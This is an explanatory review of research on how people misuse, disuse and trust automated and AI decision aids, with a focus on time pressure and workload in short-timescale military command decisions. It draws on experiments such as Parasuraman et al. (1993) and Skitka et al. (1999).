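# Automation misuse and disuse under time pressure: how well the Parasuraman and Riley taxonomy predicts the use of AI decision aids in command decisions

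## What are misuse and disuse, and which decisions are in question?

A decision aid is a system that raises an alert, diagnoses a problem, ranks options or recommends an action, while a person makes the decision or can veto it. Pilots, doctors, plant operators and military officers work with such aids, and psychologists and engineers have studied for decades how well people judge when to follow them. Much of that research uses a vocabulary that Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley set out in 1997 in the journal *Human Factors*. They defined automation as a machine carrying out a function that a person used to carry out, and they sorted people's dealings with it into use, misuse, disuse and abuse. They had autopilots, alarms and industrial controllers in mind. The same terms now appear in research on AI advice, such as *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review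 of how experimenters measure people's reliance on AI. It is harder to say whether the terms help predict what an officer will do with an AI's recommendation and thirty seconds to act.

### The four categories

Use means that an operator voluntarily turns automation on or off, whether or not the choice is wise. For example, a driver uses cruise control by turning it on for the motorway and off in town.

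Misuse is relying too much on automation, either by failing to monitor it or by following it when one should not. A driver misuses a satnav when they stop reading road signs and follow it the wrong way up a one-way street. Lee and See (2004) describe a more serious case in *Trust in Automation*. The automated navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground.

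Disuse is under-reliance, which means ignoring, switching off or overruling automation that would have helped. For example, a cook might take the battery out of a smoke alarm because it goes off whenever someone makes toast. Parasuraman and Riley thought false alarms were the most common cause of disuse. Lee and See describe a group of paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

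Unlike misuse and disuse, abuse is committed by designers and managers, when they automate a function without due regard for how this affects the operator's performance. For example, a supermarket might replace its tills with self-checkout machines and keep one assistant to deal with whatever the machines cannot handle, without anyone having designed the assistant's job. Parasuraman and Riley discuss a transit railway that did not allow its drivers manual control in bad weather, a policy that contributed to a collision. They also argued that abuse leads to misuse and disuse, so what looks like an operator's error may have originated in the system's design.

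The terms automation bias and complacency describe how misuse comes about. Automation bias means relying on an aid's output instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. Complacency means checking automation less than the situation calls for, usually while busy with other tasks.

### Acting on an alarm, and trusting its silence

Misuse produces two kinds of mistake. An omission error is missing a problem because the aid did not flag it, as when a radar operator overlooks a missile because no alarm sounded. A commission error is following an aid's wrong recommendation, as when the operator reports a missile because the alarm sounded for a flock of birds.

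Research on alarms has a matching pair of terms that describe behaviour whether or not it is mistaken. In *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004), Joachim Meyer distinguished compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is not acting while it is silent. This sense of "reliance" is narrower than the one used elsewhere, which is letting the aid determine what one does. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance in the narrow sense leads to omission errors.

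A single accuracy figure can hide this distinction. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots perform a flying task while watching for aircraft on a collision course with the help of an alert. In the first experiment, the alert missed 10 real conflicts and raised 10 false alarms for every 80 aircraft. In the second, the experimenters lowered its threshold, so it missed only 4 but raised 16 false alarms. Its accuracy was 75% in both. The pilots complied less with the second alert but did better at the flying task, as one would expect if they didn't need to check the traffic display while the alert was quiet. Saying that someone "trusts a 75% aid too much" therefore doesn't specify whether they respond too readily to its alarms or depend too much on its silence.

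### How much the machine does

Decision aids also differ in how much of the decision they take over. The usual measure is a ten-step scale that the engineers Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank proposed in 1978 and that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens restated in 2000.

| Level | What the machine does |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
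| 3 | Cuts the list to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Carries it out unless the person vetoes it within a set time |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only when its own rules call for it |
| 10 | Decides and acts with no part for the person |

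"Recommend" is level 4 and "act unless vetoed" is level 6. Decision aids, as defined here, run from level 2 to level 6, because above level 6 the person learns of the action only afterwards, if at all. The scale is rough. Sheridan himself remarked in 2000 that readers had taken the levels more seriously than expected. An alarm also does not fit naturally on the scale, because it supplies information without proposing an option. The 2000 version addressed this by applying the scale separately to four stages of work: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

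For hurried decisions, the step from level 5 to level 6 matters most. An operator who runs out of time before deciding has in effect rejected the recommendation at level 5, but has let it through at level 6. If we counted how often people "followed the aid", we would record opposite results for two operators who were equally undecided.

### Seconds, minutes and busy hands

A short-timescale command decision is a choice someone must make within seconds or a few minutes to engage a target, hold fire, assign forces or redirect them. An air-defence officer faces such a decision when an unidentified aircraft is closing on the ship, and waiting does not remove the threat because the aircraft keeps approaching. Planning next week's supply convoys is not a short-timescale decision, even if the staff relies heavily on software.

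People often call such decisions "high-pressure", a term that covers two conditions that an experimenter can vary separately. Time pressure means having less time than one would take to decide if there were no limit. Workload is the demand that all current tasks make on a person's attention. An officer with twenty seconds to assess a single radar track is short of time but has only one task. A controller watching forty tracks may have no attention to spare even if none of them has a deadline. Workload can also create a shortage of time. Wickens and Colcombe's pilots responded to conflicts more slowly when the experimenters made the flying task harder to keep steady.

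Some experiments that seem hurried set no deadline for answering. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes a study in which people looked for a camouflaged soldier in photographs of terrain. Each photograph stayed on the screen for about three-quarters of a second, but participants could then take as long as they liked to answer. Because the experiment limited only their viewing time, its results apply to command decisions only by analogy.

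### Why a bad outcome does not prove misuse

A person who follows an aid into disaster may not have misused it. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes two standards for judging reliance that researchers often confuse. Under the outcome-graded standard, reliance is appropriate if the person accepted advice that proved right or rejected advice that proved wrong. Under the strategy-graded standard, it is appropriate if the person deferred to the aid when it could be expected to do better than the person would alone, and not otherwise.

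They argue for the second standard with the case of a person who is right 60% of the time and has an aid that is right 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure of the answer and takes the aid's advice, which this time is wrong. That person over-relied if graded by outcome, but made a plainly correct choice if graded by strategy. Outcome grading can also treat identical cases differently. If two loan applicants look exactly alike on paper and the aid gives the same advice on both, but only one later defaults, the lender has relied "appropriately" on the aid for one applicant and "inappropriately" for the other, despite having no way to tell them apart.

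The practical objection to strategy grading is that somebody has to know how accurate the person and the aid each are, and on what sort of case. Past averages are the crudest basis for choosing between them. Fok and Weld point out that a person can do better by noticing features of the particular case, as an experienced photographer does when overriding a camera's automatic exposure in snow. Similarly, an officer who knew that an aid often misreads aircraft flying in formation would have reason to overrule it in that case, even if its overall record was superb.

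An operator who checks an aid's advice can make more errors than one who always follows it. Suppose a task has two options, such as hostile or not hostile, and the aid is right in 90 of 100 decisions. An operator who always follows the aid makes 10 errors, and the resulting accuracy of 90% is the aid-alone benchmark. An operator who checks the advice might catch half of the aid's 10 errors, which leaves 5, but also overrule a tenth of its 90 correct recommendations, which adds 9, for a total of 14 errors.

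Let *c* be the share of wrong advice that the operator catches and *w* the share of right advice that the operator overrules. With an aid that is right 90 times in 100, the operator makes 10(1 − *c*) + 90*w* errors, which is fewer than the aid's 10 only when *c* is more than nine times *w*. This threshold is the ratio of right advice to wrong, so the more accurate the aid, the more selective the operator must be for checking to reduce errors. With an aid that is right 60 times in 100, the ratio is 1.5, and the operator who made things worse in the earlier example makes 26 errors against the aid's 40. With an aid that is right 99 times in 100, the operator must be more than 99 times as likely to overrule a wrong recommendation as a right one.

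The calculation assumes that all errors are equally serious and that there are only two options, so rejecting a wrong answer leaves the right one. Fok and Weld imagine a task with 1,000 possible answers, an aid that is right 10% of the time, and two people who can always tell when it is wrong. Alone, one is 80% accurate and the other 50%. With the aid, they reach only 82% and 55%, because they must still find the right answer themselves whenever the aid is wrong.

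The soldier-spotting experiment provides measured values for the shares *c* and *w*. Participants saw the verdict of a "contrast detector" that was right 60%, 75% or 90% of the time, depending on their group, and then decided for themselves whether a soldier was there. They erred in 27% of the cases where the aid was wrong and in 13% of those where it was right. Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that people misused the aid more than they disused it, which is true of the rates. In the formula's terms, participants caught 73% of the wrong advice and overruled 13% of the right advice, a ratio of about 5.6 to one. At those rates, checking the aid leads to fewer errors than always following it only if the aid is right less than about 85% of the time. With an aid that is right 90 times in 100, participants would make about 14 errors, and about 12 of them would come from disuse, even though misuse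 had the higher rate. This is an illustration, since the report gives one pair of figures for all three groups.

The same report mixes the two standards. It defines misuse and disuse by what a rational decision maker would do to maximise gains or minimise losses, which is a standard of strategy, but measures them by errors, which is a standard of outcome. Someone who sensibly followed an aid that was right 90% of the time, because they could not tell its good advice from its bad, would get the worst possible score for misuse.

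Some of the 27% would have missed the soldier even without the aid. Many experimenters now ask for an answer, show the advice, and then ask again, to separate the aid's influence from the person's own mistakes. For this method, *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) defines over-reliance as changing a right answer to a wrong one after wrong advice. When the first answer already matches the advice, the method gives no evidence of reliance either way. Twenty of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this kind of sequence, but the field has not settled on common measures.

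This remedy has a drawback for command decisions, because an officer with twenty seconds does not write down an opinion before looking at the screen, and forming one first may change what people do. In related experiments from the same laboratory as the soldier study, participants saw the detector's verdict only after giving their own answer. They later had to choose whether their own answers or the detector's would earn them a reward, and 81% of those who had learned that the detector was far more accurate still chose their own. They faced a different choice, so the comparison is loose, but the result is a reason to be careful when applying findings from answer-first experiments to an operations room.

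### Labelling and predicting

A taxonomy classifies behaviour that has already happened, while a theory predicts which behaviour to expect under which conditions, so that an observation could prove it wrong. It is easy to treat a taxonomy as a theory and reason in a circle, for example by saying that a crew missed a fault because they were complacent, then citing the missed fault as evidence of their complacency. Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, criticised the concept of complacency on these grounds. They argued that the term replaces one label with another without breaking the behaviour down into things one can measure, and that it is hard to falsify. Researchers who work with such concepts answer that many experiments have tied them to measurable performance. That defence holds where an experimenter has fixed in advance how much checking the situation requires,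 but it doesn't help an investigator who has only the evidence left after an accident and the label "complacency".

Parasuraman and Riley listed influences on the use of automation, including trust, workload and risk, but warned that these influences interact and that people differ so widely that use is hard to predict. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) traces misuse and disuse to faulty choices between automated and manual control. It distinguishes operators who do not realise they have a choice from those who misjudge the value of each option. This distinction can be tested because accurate figures on the aid's performance should help the second group but do little for the first.

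The difference between labeling behavior and predicting it is greatest under time pressure. A hurried officer might follow the aid because there is no time to check it, or ignore it because there is no time to read it. The taxonomy has a term for each response, misuse for the first and disuse for the second, so neither could count as evidence against it. A theory of trust or attention has to predict one of them or specify when each will occur.

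## What do theories of trust and attention predict when time is short?

Four accounts of how people deal with automation help predict whether a hurried officer will rely too much or too little on a decision aid: Parasuraman and Riley's list of influences on use, Lee and See's theory of trust, the framework that Dzindolet and colleagues proposed, and a model of attention that Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey published in 2010. None of them is mainly about deadlines, so predictions about short decisions also have to draw on psychological research on people in a hurry. Some of the resulting predictions conflict.

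### What governs use

*Use, Misuse, Disuse, Abuse of Automation*, a 2026 summary of Parasuraman and Riley's article, reports that besides trust, workload and risk, they considered self-confidence, the effort of engaging the aid and people's attitudes to automation. Two studies found no relationship between those attitudes and how much people relied on automation.

Operators give high workload as a reason for using automation, but when experimenters made a task harder, use often stayed the same. This may be because of what Parasuraman and Riley called cognitive overhead, the effort of deciding whether and how to use an aid. A driver lost in heavy traffic needs a satnav more than usual but has less attention to spare for typing in an address. If a higher workload makes help more valuable but also harder to get, the two effects may cancel out.

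Cognitive overhead also tends to keep things as they are. Dzindolet and colleagues report the argument that it encourages misuse when the machine has the task and disuse when the person has it, because switching in either direction takes effort.

A recent US Army experiment suggests another reason why the effect of workload has been hard to establish. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 military aviators carry out several simulated flying tasks at once, with automation available for four of them. The aviators could turn it on unprompted or respond to a prompt. They followed prompts more often when they rated their workload as higher. They turned automation on unprompted more often for tasks that kept changing, such as tracking a target. If workload matters mainly when the system prompts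 the operator, experiments that rely on operators to turn automation on themselves will tend to miss its effect. However, the aviators rated their own workload, so the ratings can't establish that higher workload caused them to follow prompts.

Operators tend to rely on automation when they trust it more than they trust their own skill, and they may keep relying on it despite failures. Lee and See describe a study of a car navigation aid in which the aid's errors reduced trust and reliance more among drivers in a familiar city, who could use their own knowledge of the streets instead, than among drivers in an unfamiliar one.

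Riley built a model of how these influences affect one another and the decision to use automation, but operators differ too much for it to predict what any one of them will do. In an experiment by John Lee and Neville Moray, participants ran a simulated orange-juice pasteurisation plant for two hours a day over three days and could switch each of three subsystems between manual and automatic control. Some favoured manual control and others automation, and they rarely changed their minds, even after a subsystem failed. Any prediction about time pressure therefore has to be about a group's average behaviour.

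### Trust as a guide to reliance

Lee, who called the 1997 article "pivotal" in the title of a 2008 review for *Human Factors*, had earlier developed a theory centred on trust with Katrina See. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help someone achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. In their theory, a person has beliefs about the aid, forms an attitude of trust or distrust towards it, develops an intention to rely on it, and then does or doesn't rely on it.

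Trust combines with perceived risk, self-confidence, workload and the effort of engaging the aid to form a person's intention to rely on it. Lack of time, or a mistake in setting up the system, can then stop the person from acting on that intention. Trust therefore influences reliance but does not determine it. In the Army experiment, an extreme case, neither the aviators' general readiness to trust technology nor the trust they reported after each trial predicted how much they used the automation. With 17 participants, however, Ranes and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

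In this account, a deadline reduces reliance on automation because an operator who trusts it and intends to use it has no time to engage it. Lee and See note that, for this reason, some researchers have proposed giving automation the final authority in time-critical situations.

That argument fits automation that somebody has to switch on better than it fits recommendations that appear on the screen unasked. Officers don't have to do anything to receive those recommendations, but checking them takes time. A deadline that keeps officers from switching on an aid could therefore also keep them from questioning advice they didn't request.

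### When trust matches the aid

Lee and See describe the match between trust and capability in three ways. Calibration is how closely trust corresponds overall to the aid's capability. Trust above that capability is overtrust, which can lead to misuse, and trust below it is distrust, which can lead to disuse. Resolution is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. An officer who trusts an aid that is right 60% of the time about as much as one that is right 95% of the time has poor resolution. Specificity is how much trust attaches to a particular part of the aid or a particular moment, instead of to the whole system or its long-run record.

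An officer's trust in an aid can match its average accuracy and still be wrong for particular situations. Suppose an aid identifies aircraft correctly 98% of the time over open sea and 70% near a busy airport, and an officer meets both situations equally often. An officer whose trust matches the 84% average will trust the aid too little at sea and too much near the airport, and repeating the average to the officer would not correct either error.

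Trust may rest on what the aid has done (performance), how it works (process) or what its designers built it to do (purpose). A ship's crew with a newly installed aid has no record of its performance and probably knows little about how it works, so the crew's trust has to rest largely on purpose. In one experiment that Lee and See review, a written description of the automation's purpose was enough to give operators a high initial level of trust based on purpose. Lee and See argue that trust is volatile when it has only one basis but can survive an occasional failure when it has several.

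People also come to trust an aid by different routes. The analytic route is reasoning from evidence about how well the aid is likely to perform. The analogical route relies on rules, categories, reputation and gossip. A patient, for example, may trust a stranger in a hospital because the stranger is a surgeon. In an experiment on alarms, people responded more slowly after false alarms had occurred, but rumours that overstated the alarm's performance counteracted the effect. The affective route is emotional. A person feels uneasy when the aid does something unexpected, perhaps before being able to say why.

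Analysis takes more attention than the other two routes, and Lee and See argue that emotion can guide behaviour when people lack the mental resources for a calculated choice. They do not say what this means for deadlines, but a hurried operator would presumably depend more on reputation and feeling, and therefore on impressions formed before the emergency. Time pressure might then exaggerate the operator's existing attitude, so that someone who already distrusted the aid would ignore it more readily.

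Trust is also slow to change. According to Lee and See, a first-order differential equation can describe how it moves after a fault. In its simplest form, let *T* be the operator's trust and *C* the level that the aid's current performance deserves. Then

d*T*/d*t* = (*C* − *T*)/τ

where τ, the time constant, determines how fast trust catches up. After a time *t*, the gap between trust and capability has shrunk to e^(−*t*/τ) of its original size. Suppose τ is ten minutes and jamming degrades an aid thirty seconds before a decision. By the time of the decision, the officer's trust will have closed 1 − e^(−0.05), or about 5%, of the gap. The ten minutes are invented, and a message reading "jamming detected" would work much faster than experience. But an officer who has to learn of the problem from the aid's mistakes will make a decision lasting seconds with trust that belongs to an earlier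 situation.

A time-series model along these lines accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance in Lee and Moray's research. Some of that fit may arise because operators seldom changed their settings, which made their earlier behaviour a good predictor of their later behaviour.

Trust and reliance also reinforce each other. People who distrust an automatic controller leave it off, so they never see it working well and their trust cannot recover. A small initial difference between two operators can grow until one runs everything automatically and the other runs everything by hand. This is less of a problem for an aid that displays its advice even when no one asks for it, because people who distrust it can still see when it is right.

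### Where people look

After reviewing experiments on complacency and automation bias, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that the two overlap and that both depend on how people divide their attention between the aid and the underlying information.

Their model starts with a tendency towards complacency, which varies between people and grows when an aid is reliable and consistent. The tendency matters most when other tasks compete for attention. The operator then looks less often at the raw data, or looks at them without registering that they contradict the aid. This does no harm while the aid is right, and the habit strengthens the longer the operator sees no failure. When the aid is wrong, the habit leads to omission and commission errors. A failure that the operator notices weakens the habit, at least for a time.

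Parasuraman and Manzey found these errors among experts as well as novices, and concluded that simple practice does not remove complacency. This is easier to understand if attention is the cause. Telling people an aid's true accuracy should help those who overestimate it. It should do much less for people who already know that the aid makes mistakes but are busy with something else when it makes one.

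Lee and See attribute to Moray the objection that infrequent checking may be the best policy. Checking an aid takes attention away from other instruments, so an operator who weighs that loss against the chance of a failure will check an aid that rarely fails only occasionally, and will sometimes miss an error. A missed error therefore doesn't by itself establish complacency. The objection is consistent with the prediction that busy people will catch fewer errors, but it implies that not every error they miss should be called misuse.

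### Effort, pride and the stakes

Dzindolet and colleagues drew on research into why people in groups often achieve less than they could. Their framework has cognitive, social and motivational parts.

The cognitive part is automation bias, in which advice that appears before a person has decided offers a shortcut. The social part is a comparison between how reliable people think the aid is and how reliable they think they are. Dzindolet and colleagues call the result the perceived utility of the aid, and think that people misjudge both the aid and themselves. People expect a lot of machines. Before starting the soldier-spotting task, participants predicted that an automated detector would make about 14 errors in 200 photographs and a human adviser about 46, although the experimenters had told them that neither was perfect. But people also tend to overrate themselves, which can push them back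 towards their own judgement.

Some people choose to rely on themselves for reasons that have little to do with accuracy. When asked why they had staked a reward on their own answers, about a sixth of the participants paired with a machine said they ought to rely on themselves. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* uses the term "action error" for the extreme case, in which someone knowingly picks the option with the worse expected result. More information about the aid would not correct this kind of error.

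The motivational part is that people try harder when they think their contribution is needed, success will make a difference, and the outcome is worth the trouble. Other tasks, fatigue, boredom and cognitive overhead all add to the trouble. On this account, a tired officer with five jobs would rely on the aid. But high stakes make the effort worthwhile, and Dzindolet and colleagues conclude that in combat disuse may be a bigger problem than misuse. They suggest that among such highly motivated people "misuse may not exist at all", and mention interviews in which Gulf War soldiers described turning off their automated systems.

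The report is inconsistent on this point. It argues that larger rewards and penalties make people rely on themselves, sometimes to the point of disuse, but then predicts that raising the rewards and penalties would have reduced disuse in the laboratory's own experiments. The argument about combat also leaves out time. An officer with a strong motive to get the decision right will probably examine the raw data if there is a minute to spare, but cannot do so in five seconds.

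### What people do when they run out of time

Psychologists have described several ways people cope with a deadline. They may accelerate, going through the same steps faster. They may filter, looking only at the information that seems most important. Or they may omit steps. An officer assessing an unidentified aircraft might read the usual displays more quickly, then look only at its speed and heading, and finally skip calling another ship for a second opinion.

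In a 1988 study, John Payne, James Bettman and Eric Johnson gave people limited time to choose between gambles. Under moderate pressure, participants mostly worked faster and became slightly more selective. Under severe pressure, they also concentrated on part of the information and changed how they compared the options. In the researchers' computer simulations, a simple rule could produce better choices than a thorough method that ran out of time. Following a decision aid is a very simple rule, so a hurried person who adopts it may be choosing well.

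The effect of filtering on an aid depends on whether the officer treats its advice as important or as an extra. For example, two aids might give the same advice. The first displays it automatically, and the officer needs 3 seconds to read it. The second takes 15 seconds in total because the officer has to open a window and enter a track number. Checking either aid's advice against the raw data takes another 20 seconds.

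| Time available | Advice already on the screen | Advice the officer must call up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 seconds | Read and check it | Read and check it |
| 20 seconds | Read it without a full check | Read it without a full check |
| 10 seconds | Read it without a full check | Decide without it |
| 2 seconds | Decide without it | Decide without it |

The figures are invented, and real officers do not divide their time so precisely, but the example shows how unchecked reliance on an aid can first rise and then fall as time shrinks. The turning point depends on how long the advice takes to obtain. An experiment that compares only two time limits could therefore find either an increase or a decrease, depending on the limits chosen.

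### Six predictions

The theories and the research on deadlines together yield six predictions. Parasuraman, Riley and the other theorists stated some of them in much the same form as below, though seldom with a deadline in mind. The rest are inferences from their work.

1. People follow aids more as time shrinks. This is an inference. A deadline cuts into checking, which makes the shortcut of accepting advice more attractive, and it also makes a person's own judgement less accurate, which should favour the aid if the person notices. The prediction holds only where the advice is already visible and there is time to read it. Dzindolet and colleagues' remarks on combat run against it, as does the possibility that hurry merely strengthens existing attitudes. It would fail if people with less time adopted an aid's visible advice no more often than people with plenty of time. Simply counting how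 often they agree with the aid is not a good test, because hurried people make more random errors and so agree less often with an accurate aid, even if they are trying to follow it. A better measure is how far the advice shifts their answers from those of people who face the same deadline without an aid.

2. Following more helps with a good aid and harms with a poor one. This too is inferred, mostly by arithmetic. Let *a* be the aid's accuracy, *h* the accuracy of the person's own hurried judgement, and *f* the share of decisions in which the person simply follows the aid. Overall accuracy is then *fa* + (1 − *f*)*h*, which increases with *f* when *a* is greater than *h* and decreases when it is smaller. Suppose an officer working alone is right 90% of the time with a minute to decide and 65% of the time with ten seconds. An aid that is right 80% of the time is a poor one for the unhurried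 officer and a good one for the hurried officer. If the deadline raises *f* from a quarter to three-quarters, accuracy at ten seconds is 76%, where it would have been 69% had *f* stayed the same. With an aid that is right half the time, it is 54% where it would have been 61%. The formula assumes that people follow good and bad advice equally readily. Evidence against the prediction would be a deadline that made people follow a poor aid more often without leaving them worse off than unaided people with the same deadline. They would have to be telling good advice from bad even in a hurry.

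3. Checking falls, so more of the aid's errors get through, above all when other tasks compete for attention. The part about competing tasks is well established as theory. Parasuraman and Riley named workload among the influences on monitoring, and it is central to the model that Parasuraman and Manzey proposed. They were thinking of operators with several jobs, however, and it is an extension to say that a deadline on a single job has a similar though weaker effect. If busy people caught as many of an aid's errors as people with nothing else to do, the prediction would be wrong. It would also be in trouble if people looked at the raw data less often but let no more errors through, since that would mean they had dropped only the checks that were of no use.

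4. People ignore aids with many false alarms, even in a hurry. Parasuraman and Riley stated the first half, and traced the problem to designers who set an alarm's threshold without considering how rare the danger is. The second half is an inference from the slowness with which trust changes: someone who has learned over weeks to disregard an alarm will not unlearn it in ten seconds. There is a reasonable case for the opposite view. A person with no time to investigate may act on the alarm just to be safe, and Lee and See cite an experiment in which more urgent warnings increased compliance even though false alarms were frequent. The prediction fails if a deadline removes the difference between people's responses to an alarm that is usually false and their responses to one that is usually right.

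5. In a hurry, people drop aids that take effort to call up or understand. This comes close to what the theorists wrote. Cognitive overhead can deter people from using a helpful aid, and lack of time can prevent them from engaging one they trust. Lee and See add, citing earlier research, that designers must fit the amount of supporting information to the time available for the decision, which suggests that long explanations will go unread. The prediction applies to aids that are off until someone turns them on. If the aid is already running, the same effort would discourage people from switching it off. A finding that people open an on-demand aid, or read its explanations, as often under a tight deadline as without one would count against the prediction, provided that doing so takes an appreciable part of the time they have.

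6. People miss errors without visible signs most. Parasuraman and Riley named the salience of indicators of the automation's state as an influence on monitoring. The step from there to the content of an aid's advice is an inference. If an aid reports an airliner flying at minus 4,000 feet, the number itself invites suspicion. If it labels the airliner a fighter and gives a plausible speed and height, only a comparison with other information will reveal the mistake, and a deadline removes the time for that comparison. Shortening the time should therefore increase misses of plausible errors more than misses of glaring ones. If hurried people missed both kinds equally often, the explanation would more likely be that they look at the screen without taking in what is on it. One monitoring experiment that Dzindolet and colleagues cite gives some reason for doubt, because making the automation's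 failures more conspicuous did not help participants catch them.

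## Why do busy operators miss an aid's errors?

Prediction 3 was that people under pressure check an aid less and so let more of its errors through, especially when other tasks compete for their attention. Psychologists have been testing the effect of competing tasks since the early 1990s, mostly on desktop flight simulators where one person does several jobs at once. Participants have too much to watch, but researchers usually don't shorten the time they have to decide. The results are therefore more relevant to a hurried officer's workload than to the deadline.

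### The 1993 experiments

The best-known result comes from Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*. They had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants managed the fuel by hand and did a manual tracking task, which meant continually correcting a drifting marker. An automated routine monitored the aircraft's systems for malfunctions, and participants had to catch any it missed. For some participants, the routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low, while for the others the share alternated between low and high every ten minutes.

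After about 20 minutes, participants whose automated routine had constant reliability caught far fewer of its failures than those whose routine varied in reliability. When monitoring was the only task, participants caught failures very efficiently, and constant reliability made no difference.

People missed failures when they were busy and the automation's reliability was constant. The failures were visible enough to detect, since people with no other tasks saw them. Being busy was not enough to cause the misses, because the participants with variable reliability had the same three tasks. Parasuraman and Manzey later proposed an attention model to explain this pattern.

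Some participants in the constant condition used a routine that performed poorly throughout, so a good record can't fully explain why people stop checking. They may also stop because the routine's reliability doesn't change. The effect took about 20 minutes to appear, so a short experiment could miss it, and an officer who has used the same aid through months of quiet watches is probably more prone to it than one who started using it that day.

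Too little work may be as harmful as too much. Young and Stanton propose in *Attention and automation* that a person's capacity for attention shrinks to fit the demand, which leaves an underloaded operator with less to draw on when something goes wrong. The single-task participants showed no sign of this, but a laboratory session is a weak test of how a radar operator performs on a long, uneventful night.

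### The same events with and without an aid

The 1993 experiments compared one kind of automation with another. In a 1999 study, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick asked whether people would miss the same events without an aid. Skitka describes the experiment in detail in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each completed eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They followed a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button whenever they passed a waypoint on a map, and pressed another when a gauge went into the red. A gauge returned to normal after ten seconds, so anyone who had not responded by then had missed the event.

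Half the students also had an aid that announced events and recommended which button to press. Over 100 events, it was right 88 times, failed to announce an event 6 times and gave a wrong instruction 6 times. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always accurate.

Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (41%), compared with 0.18 (3%) for students without it. The gap is about one and a half standard deviations, which is very large for a psychology experiment. (The report's discussion gives the aided group's accuracy on these events as 65%, but its averages imply 59%.) Aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (65%), although the contrary evidence was on the same screen and they knew it was reliable. Nearly a quarter followed all six.

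Yet the aided group did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses in 100 against 83.68 for the unaided group. The aided students made about 11 more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid got right and about 6 fewer on the 12 where it failed. They caught 47% of the aid's failures and went wrong on just under 6% of the events it handled correctly, a ratio of about 8.3 to one. By the earlier formula for checking, they needed a ratio above 7.3 to one to beat an aid that is right 88 times in 100, and they beat the aid by less than one correct response. The aid reduced total errors, but a commander might still reject it if the six extra errors were the serious ones.

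Overtrust explains the errors poorly. The aid announced 94% of events, but the students who used it estimated that it had announced 81%, and they underestimated the accuracy of its instructions by about as much. By Lee and See's definition they distrusted the aid, which should have led to disuse, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Within the group, students who thought the aid failed more often made fewer errors, and those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map made more. But these are correlations among 39 people, and the students may have formed their opinions partly by noticing the aid's mistakes.

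### Overlooked or discounted?

A person who follows an aid's wrong instruction may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked and decided the aid was more likely to be right. Skitka tried to separate these possibilities with written scenarios. In one, participants imagined supervising a nuclear reactor whose computer and gauges disagreed about whether the core was overheating. They read how reliable each source was and decided whether to shut the reactor down. They did this 18 times, with varying reliabilities and risks. Skitka scored each choice +1 for following the computer and −1 for following the gauges.

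The average was 0.04, so participants had no overall preference for the computer. They were more likely to follow either source when it was more reliable. Scenarios about an aeroplane and a car also produced no general bias towards the computer. Skitka concludes that the students in the simulator had not looked at the contrary evidence, because people do not discount such evidence when it is in front of them. This fits an attention-based explanation, though participants in the scenarios had no other tasks and nothing real at stake.

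The reactor scenario did reveal a different bias, in that participants leaned towards shutting the reactor down whichever source recommended it. The average was 0.36 when the computer indicated a shutdown and −0.38 when the gauges did. Decision aids usually recommend doing something, so some apparent deference to a machine may be a preference for action. If so, operators may comply more with an aid that recommends engaging a target than with an equally accurate one that recommends holding fire.

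Operators may miss an aid's errors even when they believe they have checked for them. Mosier, Skitka and Heers (1998) had professional pilots of "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which screens replace most of the dials, fly simulated flights where they could make both omission and commission errors. When the pilots later described how they had decided, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that had not been present. They may have looked without taking in what they saw, or they may have rebuilt the memory afterwards to fit the decision. Either way, an operator's sincere account of having checked is poor evidence that the check took place.

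Wrong advice also reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015). Participants ran a simulated process-control system with an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then either disappeared or gave wrong advice. Missing advice presumably did less harm because participants could see it was gone and knew they had to work out the answer themselves. Skitka's students had no such cue because their aid was also silent when nothing was wrong, so its silence during a real event looked normal.

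### Expertise and a second pair of eyes

Professionals, like students, can accept bad advice from an aid. In an experiment reported in 1994 by Charles Layton, Philip Smith and Elaine McCoy, airline pilots used planning software to reroute flights around bad weather. With one version, the pilots sketched their own routes and the computer worked out the consequences. Another version also proposed a route. When that proposal was poor, pilots who had seen it were more likely to choose it than pilots who had to sketch their own. The pilots weren't doing a tracking task at the same time, so competing tasks can't be the only reason why people accept bad advice.

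Mosier and colleagues tried to reduce errors by making some pilots accountable for their performance, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable, whatever the experimenters had told them, double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors. Conscientious pilots may both feel accountable and check more, so this doesn't establish that feeling accountable prevents errors.

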